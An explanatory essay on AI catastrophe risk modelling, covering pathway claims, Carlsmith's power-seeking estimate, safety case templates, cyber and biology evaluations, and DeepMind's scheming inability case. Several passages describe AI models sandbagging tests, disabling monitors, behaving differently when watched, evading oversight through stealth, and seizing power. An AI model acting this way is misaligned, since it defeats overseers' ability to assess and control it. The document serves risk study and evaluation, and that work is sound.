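Testers can try to refute a risk claim that names a pathway. In Meta's cyber tests, for example, a model gets ten attempts at each simple hacking exercise. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta concludes that its cyber risk is "moderate or lower". Otherwise, it faces harder tests, such as an attack on a network of several machines with standard defences. A developer cannot work out which safeguard to build from a bare claim that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe.

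Meta drew a stronger conclusion from such tests in its 2025 framework. Each threat scenario described an essential part of the route to a catastrophe, and if a model could not enable that part, Meta concluded that nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe. Like any inability argument, this works only if every route needs the missing ability. A model that can't break into a well-defended company network might still help criminals run scams that cause equally large losses. Meta dropped this inference in the 2026 version and now says that its scenarios are meant to cover the whole route.

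The rule also responds to doubts about risk estimates that aren't based on a pathway to harm. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) examine what could justify such estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of similar cars, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physical theory. Human extinction by AI has no comparable past cases, and no comparable theory predicts what future AI systems will do. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call turning it into numbers "pseudo-quantification". They add that governments have to prioritise among risks and, for example, don't worry much about an alien invasion.

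Data on harm from today's AI do not solve the problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from deaths AI has already caused. There are too few deaths for a good trendline. The result would probably be a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

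Naming a pathway does not by itself make a risk estimate reliable. If nobody has measured how likely any of the steps are, multiplying their estimated probabilities only produces another guess. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) says that little empirical evidence supports estimates of AI catastrophe, and recommends that analysts also express uncertainty in ways other than probabilities.

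Collman, Rogero and Brewer draw the opposite lesson in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superhuman AI would probably end in disaster, and they want companies to put a number on their uncertainty even if it is a guess. Their example is Anthropic's 2025 policy on highly persuasive models, in which the company acknowledged the risk but made no commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. They reply that Anthropic could justify leaving persuasion out by claiming that the chance of it causing a catastrophe is below some stated figure, but not by citing a lack of understanding.

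Meta justifies its first criterion on the grounds that it makes the framework implementable and evidence-led. That is a reason to test some risks before others, but it is not evidence that the excluded risks are small. A company that releases a model after testing only the included risks still accepts the rest, whatever their size. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

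### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an outcome can be predictable when the route to it is not. An amateur who plays a top chess program can be almost certain of losing but can't predict the program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that not knowing how a superhuman AI with hostile aims would defeat humanity is likewise no reason to expect humanity to win.

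They are right about chess, and the chess prediction has good evidence behind it. In the usual form of the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a lead of 400 points the expected score is about 0.91, and with a lead of 1,000 it is about 0.997. The formula contains no moves. It does contain a cause, the gap in skill, which anyone can check because the ratings come from the results of earlier games.

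Chess also meets several conditions that have to be established in the case of AI. The players want opposite results, they start with equal forces, and the game is complicated enough for skill to decide it. Noughts and crosses is too simple for that, since a careful child can draw against anyone. A grandmaster who starts a chess game with an extra queen has a good chance against a program that would otherwise win easily. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the off switch, but there is no record of earlier conflicts from which to estimate how much that advantage would help.

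In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examines a similar argument, that humans should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves because humans' greater intelligence has put the fate of chimpanzees in human hands. He finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas developers control many aspects of how they build AI.

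The chess argument therefore justifies predicting a catastrophe without describing its steps, but not without identifying its cause. Someone who predicts that AI will defeat humanity by unknown means still has to show that AI systems will greatly exceed humans in the abilities that matter, that their aims will conflict with human aims, and that their advantage will outweigh humanity's head start. Each of these claims can be assessed against evidence without specifying a weapon or a plan.

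Meta has moved towards this position for loss of control, which it added in 2026. It treats the failure of a control mechanism as the outcome, rather than trying to list the catastrophes that could follow, because many "may not be reasonably foreseeable". Such failures include developers losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment or to monitor it in operation. Meta then describes routes to these failures, such as a model disabling its monitors or behaving differently when it recognises a test. Although Meta has the most explicit pathway rule of the companies, it assumes the last step, from control failure to catastrophe, stating in a footnote that catastrophic harm would "eventually materialize" from a system that no longer performs as intended.

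### Harms with many small causes

Some harms might have no single route because they have many small causes. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event causes the catastrophe, typically after a superintelligent system escapes control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an unrecoverable collapse.

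Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into homes through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Weakened markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

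This is a named pathway in a loose sense, but it fits badly into a safety case for one model. Suppose a society collapses if it faces more than 100 units of disruption, and 150 AI systems each add one unit. Removing any one system would leave 149 units, which is still enough to cause the collapse, so each developer can truthfully say that its system made no difference. A regulator could therefore approve 150 sound safety cases and still fail to prevent the collapse. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor separate sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system, along with central oversight of the most advanced AI.

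Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting effects, and replies that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how societies work and gives researchers reason to look for critical thresholds and early warnings. This answers the charge that the hypothesis is useless, but the hypothesis is still untested. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to model the feedback loops and validate the models against historical data. Until they do, the scenario shows that a gradual catastrophe is conceivable but provides little evidence about its probability.

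### When detail makes a story more convincing

The vivid detail of the MISTER scenario can make it seem more probable than it is. Each detail added to a scenario lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, because the probabilities of a pathway's steps multiply. But the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people often judge a more detailed scenario to be more probable. They described a woman called Linda as outspoken and concerned with social justice, then asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

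Another of their experiments closely resembles the choice between an outcome claim and a pathway claim. They asked one group of students for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group for the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by an earthquake, even though the first event includes the second.

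Professional forecasters made the same error. At a 1982 conference, one group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group gave 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

These averages are inconsistent, but the experiments do not show which was wrong. The invasion story may have made a suspension of relations seem too likely. The forecasters who had no story may also have set their figure too low because no cause came to mind. A developer who requires a pathway could make both errors at once, overrating the scenarios that someone has described well and underrating the rest.

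### When multiplying stages makes an estimate too low

Assigning a probability to each step helps keep a good story from making a risk seem more likely than it is, but it can also make the estimate too low. Carlsmith divides the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises about the world by 2070. The systems in question make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

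| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
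| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5%, is very sensitive to its inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the premises, but small changes would have been enough. For example, raising the first five by 6 to 12 percentage points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, increases the total to 10.4%.

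Carlsmith discusses two ways such a chain can produce too low a probability. First, people may be reluctant to assign very high probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the product. A person who never goes above 90% can give a six-stage argument at most 53%, and a twelve-stage version of the same argument at most 28%. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Second, people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If two events each have a 50% chance, but the second has a 90% chance if the first occurs, the probability of both is 45%. Someone who forgets to update will calculate 25%.

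Carlsmith checked his estimate by restating the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weak because he chose the figures to be consistent with his original ones, and he says the exercise probably does little to remove the biases. He also warns that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. Some outcomes require many steps, and an analyst who merges those steps into one could overestimate the outcomes' probability as easily as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did.

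Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls the report clear and well-reasoned but its 5% figure "much too low". He objected to the argument's structure in a 2022 essay, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so one false premise is enough to prevent it. Soares instead thinks survival has many requirements. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of aligning AI, the organisation that builds it has to use the solution, and the wider world has to be in a state that lets this work. If each of these had a 50% chance given the others, a good outcome would have a 12.5% chance.

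The arithmetic is sound in both cases, so the disagreement is about whether humanity's defences back each other up or a single failure is fatal. Carlsmith's fifth premise depends heavily on this. He gives it only 40% because a trillion-dollar failure might lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements before humanity lost control. Someone who expected those responses to fail would give it a much higher probability. At 90%, with the other premises unchanged, his overall estimate would be 11.6%.

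Carlsmith's figure also covers only one type of catastrophe. He calls it a lower bound because AI could seize power even if some of the six premises are false. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for these cases, a rough estimate of the power-seeking risk that the six premises leave out. He adds nothing for catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power themselves, or in which misaligned systems cause disaster without seeking power. Someone who quotes his 5% as the total risk from AI is therefore treating a pathway claim as an outcome claim and assuming that the other routes carry no risk.

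## Building and measuring a pathway claim

An analyst who wants to test a pathway claim starts from an outcome that society wants to avoid and works down to something a laboratory can measure. The work has five stages:

1. Choose scenarios that could lead to the outcome.
2. Split each scenario into steps.
3. Look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers today, and ask which of them AI could remove.
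4. Pick a proxy evaluation for each of those steps, meaning a test whose result stands in for an ability or event that nobody can test directly.
5. Set a pass mark.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through these stages for cyberattacks. It presents a template for an inability argument, which has to hold even if the model has no safeguards.

### From an outcome to a set of scenarios

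The template begins with the claim that releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable" because test results can't yet support that much precision. For cyber risk, they divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. These categories cover every attack by definition, but a developer can only test a model on attacks that somebody has already thought of. For novel attacks, the developer instead commits to monitoring how people use the model, revising the safety case if something new appears, and taking the model offline in an emergency.

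The "novel" branch is the template's version of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, and it depends on the developer's promise to respond rather than on a measurement. Among the defeaters Goemans and colleagues list are that harm might spread faster than the developer can react and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. They also point out that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can copy them.

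For conventional attacks, a scenario combines an attacker, a method and a target. Even five kinds of attacker, six methods and four kinds of target make 120 scenarios, which is too many to test. Goemans and colleagues therefore have the developer test at least the scenarios that demand the least skill. They reason that if a model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous in other scenarios. In their main example, a person with little technical training uses the model to find and exploit software weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model does not raise this person to the next tier of skill, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

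This shortcut assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for models. A model might fail at a task that any novice can do and still find flaws that experts miss, so a pass on the easy scenarios would be weak evidence about the hard ones. The template also measures only skill. A model that lets an attacker attempt a thousand times as many attacks without making them more skilled would pass. Goemans and colleagues name the scale and frequency of attacks as a subject for further research.

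They also assume that risks that are acceptable individually stay acceptable when added together. If a developer tolerates a yearly risk of 0.05% from each of ten scenarios, the total is about 0.5% a year. A reviewer can't notice this if the safety case has no numbers.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have two standard diagrams for splitting a scenario into steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

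A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backwards to its causes. The analyst joins causes with AND where the outcome needs all of them, and with OR where any one is enough. A simple tree for "an attacker takes control of a company's network" might require all of the following:

- The attacker gets in, either by deceiving an employee OR by exploiting a software flaw.
- The attacker gains an administrator's powers.
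- The defenders fail to stop the intrusion in time.

An analyst can read the minimal cut sets off such a tree. These are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the outcome. This tree has two: one contains the deceived employee, the administrator's powers and the slow defenders, and the other has the software flaw instead of the deceived employee. The administrator's powers and the slow defenders appear in both sets, so a safeguard on either protects against both routes, while better employee training protects against only one.

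An event tree runs forwards from a single starting event and branches at each point where a defence could succeed or fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one that begins when a company releases a model that can write very convincing phishing messages. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Analysts often join a fault tree and an event tree at a central event to form a bow tie diagram, with the event's causes and the barriers against them on the left and its consequences on the right.

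Probabilistic risk assessment combines diagrams like these with estimates of how often each part fails. The method became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why the method doesn't transfer directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their known failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. It can also fail in ways that nobody drew on the diagram, and its developers may retrain it after the assessment.

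Wisakanto and colleagues start from "aspects" of the system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can access. Assessors trace routes in both directions, forwards from an aspect to the harms it could cause and backwards from an area of possible harm to the aspects that would enable it. Suppose that a model writes very persuasive messages. Working forwards, an assessor might think of fraud against bank customers. Working backwards from a regional power cut, the assessor might think of persuasive messages that deceive the engineers who maintain the control systems. The backward search finds a route that the forward search missed, but assessors cannot tell from these searches how many routes both missed.

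Assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, such as one for each power of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. When nobody has data, exact figures would imply more precision than assessors have, but bands are often too wide to settle a decision. If the tolerable limit is 1 in 5,000 a year and the assessor's band runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the system's risk could be above or below the limit.

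### Choosing a test and a pass mark

For the untrained attacker scenario, Goemans and colleagues use two sets of hacking exercises, one for finding software weaknesses and one for exploiting them. The model passes an exercise by retrieving a short piece of text hidden in a target system. Exercises like these are easy to grade automatically, and designers can set them at any level of difficulty.

Testers set the pass mark by measuring how well untrained people and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search. The model fails the test if it brings an untrained person up to the apprentices' score. Testers can give the model to volunteers and measure how much their scores improve, or let the model attempt the exercises as an agent. Goemans and colleagues want the agent tests because an attacker might build an automated system around the model that does better than the attacker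 could by chatting with it.

The test supports the pathway claim only if a model that fails the exercises would also be unable to help with an attack. Experiments and expert opinion can support this assumption, but Goemans and colleagues list several reasons to doubt it. A developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to choose exercises the model does badly on. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the scenarios may leave them out. A state might also train the model on private data about software flaws and so get more out of the model than any tester did.

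A low score can also understate what the model can do. The testers may have given it poor instructions or tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models available then were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Two years later, Anterola and colleagues treat it as a real possibility. In Anthropic's trials of help with biology, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less useful than its predecessor, and Anterola and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The trials were small, so chance could also explain the difference.

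In the template, every claim counts as simply true once the evidence supports it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could attach probabilities instead, which would make a long argument look less secure. If a conclusion depends on eight independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all eight are true is about 66%.

Even with a perfect test, the template does not calculate how much harm would follow if a model reached the apprentices' score, or how much harm a model just below it could do. Touzet and colleagues object to this practice in general. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its result, because it is not measured in units of harm and leaves out attackers' goals and targets. They conclude that safety cases should draw on risk models and cannot replace them. This criticism is fair for this template, but less so for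 a case whose top-level claim sets a numerical limit, such as the RobotCorp draft.

### Calculating the harm from a pathway

Anterola and colleagues give formulas that lead from test results to an amount of harm. For one pathway, the expected harm in a year is

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. AI's contribution is the difference from a baseline without it:

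AI's contribution = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)

Suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year without AI, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs victims $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $450 million, an increase of $250 million. Either change alone would add $100 million. An evaluation that measures only the success rate would therefore miss more than half of the increase.

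When a pathway needs several steps, P is the product of their conditional probabilities and is very sensitive to them. Five steps at 0.5 each give about 3%, and five steps at 0.8 give about 33%. Two experts with these estimates differ by 0.3 on each step, which is an ordinary disagreement about events nobody has observed, but they differ tenfold on the result.

Very different situations can produce the same total. Four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.05 also give about 3%. AI that perfects one of the four easy steps then raises the total only to 3.6%, while AI that lifts the hard step to 0.9 raises it to 59%. This is why analysts look for bottlenecks, and why a model's high score on an easy step may mean little.

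For alternative steps, where either of two routes is enough, the formula is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose the attacker in the fault tree has a 0.3 chance of deceiving an employee and a 0.2 chance of exploiting a flaw. The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If the attacker then has a 0.5 chance of gaining an administrator's powers and a 0.4 chance of escaping the defenders, the whole attack succeeds 8.8% of the time. Doubling the chance of gaining an administrator's powers doubles that figure to 17.6%, but doubling the chance of deceiving an employee raises it only to 13.6%, because the attacker already had another way in.

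The formula for alternatives holds only if the two routes succeed or fail independently. If the companies that train their staff badly are also the ones that neglect their software, the chance of getting in is lower than 0.44 and could be as low as 0.3.

When an attack requires every step, dependence between steps can instead make the true chance of success higher than the calculated one. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five steps with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. A tester who recruits a fresh mixed group for each step will measure 0.5 at each step and calculate an overall success rate of 3%. The true figure is about 30%, because nearly everyone who passes the early steps is skilled and will probably pass the rest. The product rule is still correct, but the tester has put the wrong numbers into it. Anterola and colleagues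 say that their cyber figures do not allow for differences in attackers' skill from one step to the next.

One remedy is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. Jackson and colleagues favour these networks because they make the dependencies explicit and let analysts update the estimates as test results arrive. But a network needs many more probabilities than a simple chain, and experts find it hard to supply good ones.

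### What the cyber figures rest on

Anterola and colleagues apply their formulas to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. They estimate that public access to a model of this ability would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. The calculation starts from the $500 billion estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every dollar figure scales with this baseline, so its uncertainty alone widens the $68 billion to a range of about $14 billion to $136 billion. The baseline comes from surveys of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the whole world, and from data on security spending. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

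They chose most of the other inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. These include how the baseline divides among ten pathways, how much AI raises the number of attempts and the success rate, and how much a restricted release would reduce attackers' access. Because they fitted the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, the pathways can't be used to check that total independently. For one pathway, they multiplied step-by-step estimates from a study of ransomware and got about 8%. They leave this figure out of the total and call it a placeholder because their scenario has different bottlenecks.

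The calculation also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing, where Anterola and colleagues believe defensive AI is most mature. If defenders cancelled out all of this added harm, $18 billion would remain. Using the lowest baseline as well would reduce the figure to about $3.7 billion. The conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm a year therefore holds under both changes, but it still depends on the figures chosen for how much AI helps with the remaining attacks.

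If most of the harm comes from high-volume crime, attackers' skill is the wrong basis for a pass mark. But the 73% figure depends on how Anterola and colleagues divided the baseline, and they warn against treating it as a finding.

The proposed pass mark is based on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, rather than on the dollar figures. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero within a fixed computing budget. The budget matters because models kept improving as testers let them run for longer. No model before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two attempts out of ten, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in six out of ten.

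Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid relying on a single lucky run. This does not work, because with the type of interval they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts puts the lower end at 0.25%, which meets the requirement. Ten failures in ten attempts are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%.

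They say that this threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. That makes it easy for outsiders to check, but it also means that the last step from outcome to test is missing, because the harm estimates don't determine the threshold. Koessler and colleagues wanted developers to find the ability at which risk passes a limit and to put the threshold there. A first completed attack is a memorable point, but nothing in the calculation shows that harm reaches the tolerable limit there.

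### Why biology has no threshold yet

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to set a threshold. For cybercrime, analysts can correct a bad estimate using records of attempts, successes and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that all three terms of the formula are guesses. Experts can make these guesses more carefully, but they have no data to test them against.

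Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole chain of steps, has been validated by researchers at several companies, and has a top score that models have not already reached. Existing tests mostly cover knowledge and planning, where models already do very well. The later steps depend on materials and hands-on skill, and as long as those steps remain very unlikely to succeed, better information adds little to the chance of completing the whole chain.

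They warn against taking too much comfort from this. An attacker may have several ways to complete a physical step, and if three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27%. Laboratory automation could also remove the need for manual skill in some tasks, leaving only the need for instructions. They would like to require extra safeguards once AI doubles an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of simulated scenarios, with the gain coming from the hands-on steps. Nobody has yet produced the estimates needed for such a simulation.

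According to Touzet and colleagues, analysts usually fill such gaps by questioning a varied panel of experts through a formal procedure. They train the experts to judge probabilities, and they record a range for each step instead of a single figure. A computer then draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together, repeating this thousands of times (Monte Carlo simulation). If the probability of each of five steps could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8, the results average about 12% but can range from 3% to 33%. Anterola and colleagues give single figures for cyber risk and leave this stage to later work.

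It is still unclear how to tell a good risk model from a bad one. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list unsettled questions, including how to validate a model, how finely to divide a scenario, how to cover the whole range of risks, how to combine expert judgement with test data, and who should build and update the models. These questions already have legal consequences, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it means. Two companies could therefore follow the code with methods that produce very different results for the same AI model.

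### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Measurements of single steps are the best evidence available for these models. The largest for hands-on biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

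The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), and five without (6.6%). The trial therefore found no benefit on this measure, but it had too few successes to rule one out. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The data are compatible with anything from a three-quarters reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

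Other results suggest a modest benefit. Cell culture was the task with the most successes, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at it, against 55% of the other group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people carry an early lead into the later steps.

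The trial provides evidence about one link in a biological pathway, laboratory work by an untrained person. If the factor of 1.4 held for that whole link and nothing else changed, it would raise the pathway's probability by 40%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how likely the pathway already was, which the trial does not measure. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials. They did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project, and some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. Other conditions may have made AI look less useful than it would be to a determined attacker. Participants worked for at most 156 hours and could not study at home, and 40% of the AI group never gave the models a picture of their work.

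Before the trial, models had already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but in the trial they gave novices little measurable help with laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. A developer who used the written tests as a proxy for help to novices would have overestimated the danger from these models.

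This result will soon be out of date. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were released while it was running, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several stronger models since. Users also become better at getting help from AI. Hong and colleagues say that their figures may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. The trial supports a claim about novices using models from mid-2025. A developer who cited it for a model released in December 2026 would need a separate argument that the difference between the models doesn't matter.

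### A simulated company network

For cyberattacks, testers can measure more of the pathway, because a model can attack a copy of a network without hurting anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results of the hardest such test so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In AISI's earlier simulations, the designers planted a weak path for models to find. They did not do so in Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences.

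The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the research systems without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this test is above 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

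These results rule out any inability argument that relies on the two models being unable to break into a hardened network. They are also closely relevant to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about developing new kinds of attack from a general goal, because the models were given only an objective and developed their own tools and techniques. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating at its launch in November, and that AISI considers the results consistent with that rating for both models.

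The test provides evidence about the fault tree's steps from a first connection to an administrator's powers, but it almost entirely omits the defenders. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the test's main limits. The network had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small, had no real users and ran entirely on-premises, which is unusual for a company today. The testers did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

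Some of these limits make the models look more dangerous than they would be in practice, and others may make them look less dangerous. Zorz notes that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The low price also affects the number of attempts, a part of the formula that the test does not cover. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts on networks like this one would cost $168,000 in model use. If live defenders stopped 99% of them, ten would still succeed. Anterola and colleagues assumed that the number of attempts grows in proportion to today's, but warned that this would be too low once models could attack without human labour.

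Cyber tests go out of date even faster than laboratory trials. In April 2026, AISI reported the first complete run of The Last Ones, a test with a small, weakly defended network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy and, according to its chief executive, expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. Both of the newer models solved it the first time AISI tested them, GPT-6.2 Astra doing so seven months after the first complete run of The Last Ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures could have supported an inability argument for that model, but they did not indicate how soon its successors would succeed every time.

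## Google DeepMind's scheming case and its external review

Analysts can estimate parts of a cyberattack from crime records and simulated networks, but nobody has comparable records for scheming, where the attacker is the model itself. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued without such records that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company, whatever its aims, because it lacked the abilities that scheming requires. Their argument appeared in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. In April 2026, six outside specialists published a critical review of it, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

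### An argument from two necessary conditions

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises the reasoning. The company expects a scheming model to do serious damage in three main ways: by sabotaging code, research or the decisions that people make with its help. Phuong and colleagues argue that this takes two abilities. One is situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. A basic level is enough. The other is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, which the model needs at the level of the most skilled humans. The argument has three steps:

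1. A misaligned model can cause severe harm only if it has both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The third step follows from the first two. The developer does not have to determine the model's goals, list every possible act of sabotage or show that the model lacks both abilities. But like any inability argument, the argument fails if the model could cause severe harm without the missing ability.

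Tests of the model support only the second step. If B stands for "the model has both abilities", the probability of severe harm is

P(harm) = P(B) × P(harm given B) + P(not B) × P(harm given not B)

and the first step sets the last factor to zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with both abilities has a 5% chance of causing severe harm in a year and a model without them has a 0.2% chance. If test results lower the probability of B from 20% to 1%, the total falls from 1.16% to about 0.25%. Four-fifths of what is left comes from the possibility that the model lacks an ability and causes severe harm anyway. Further tests of stealth and awareness cannot reduce that part.

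### Sixteen tests

Phuong and colleagues built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model has to reach a hidden or forbidden goal without raising suspicion. In one, it works as a customer-support agent and can resolve more requests by breaking the rules, but another system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In the awareness tests, the model typically has to notice that something about its own setup prevents it from finishing a task.

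Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on most of these tests, and Google reports broadly similar results for its successor. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. (The report counts five stealth tests in one place and four in another.)

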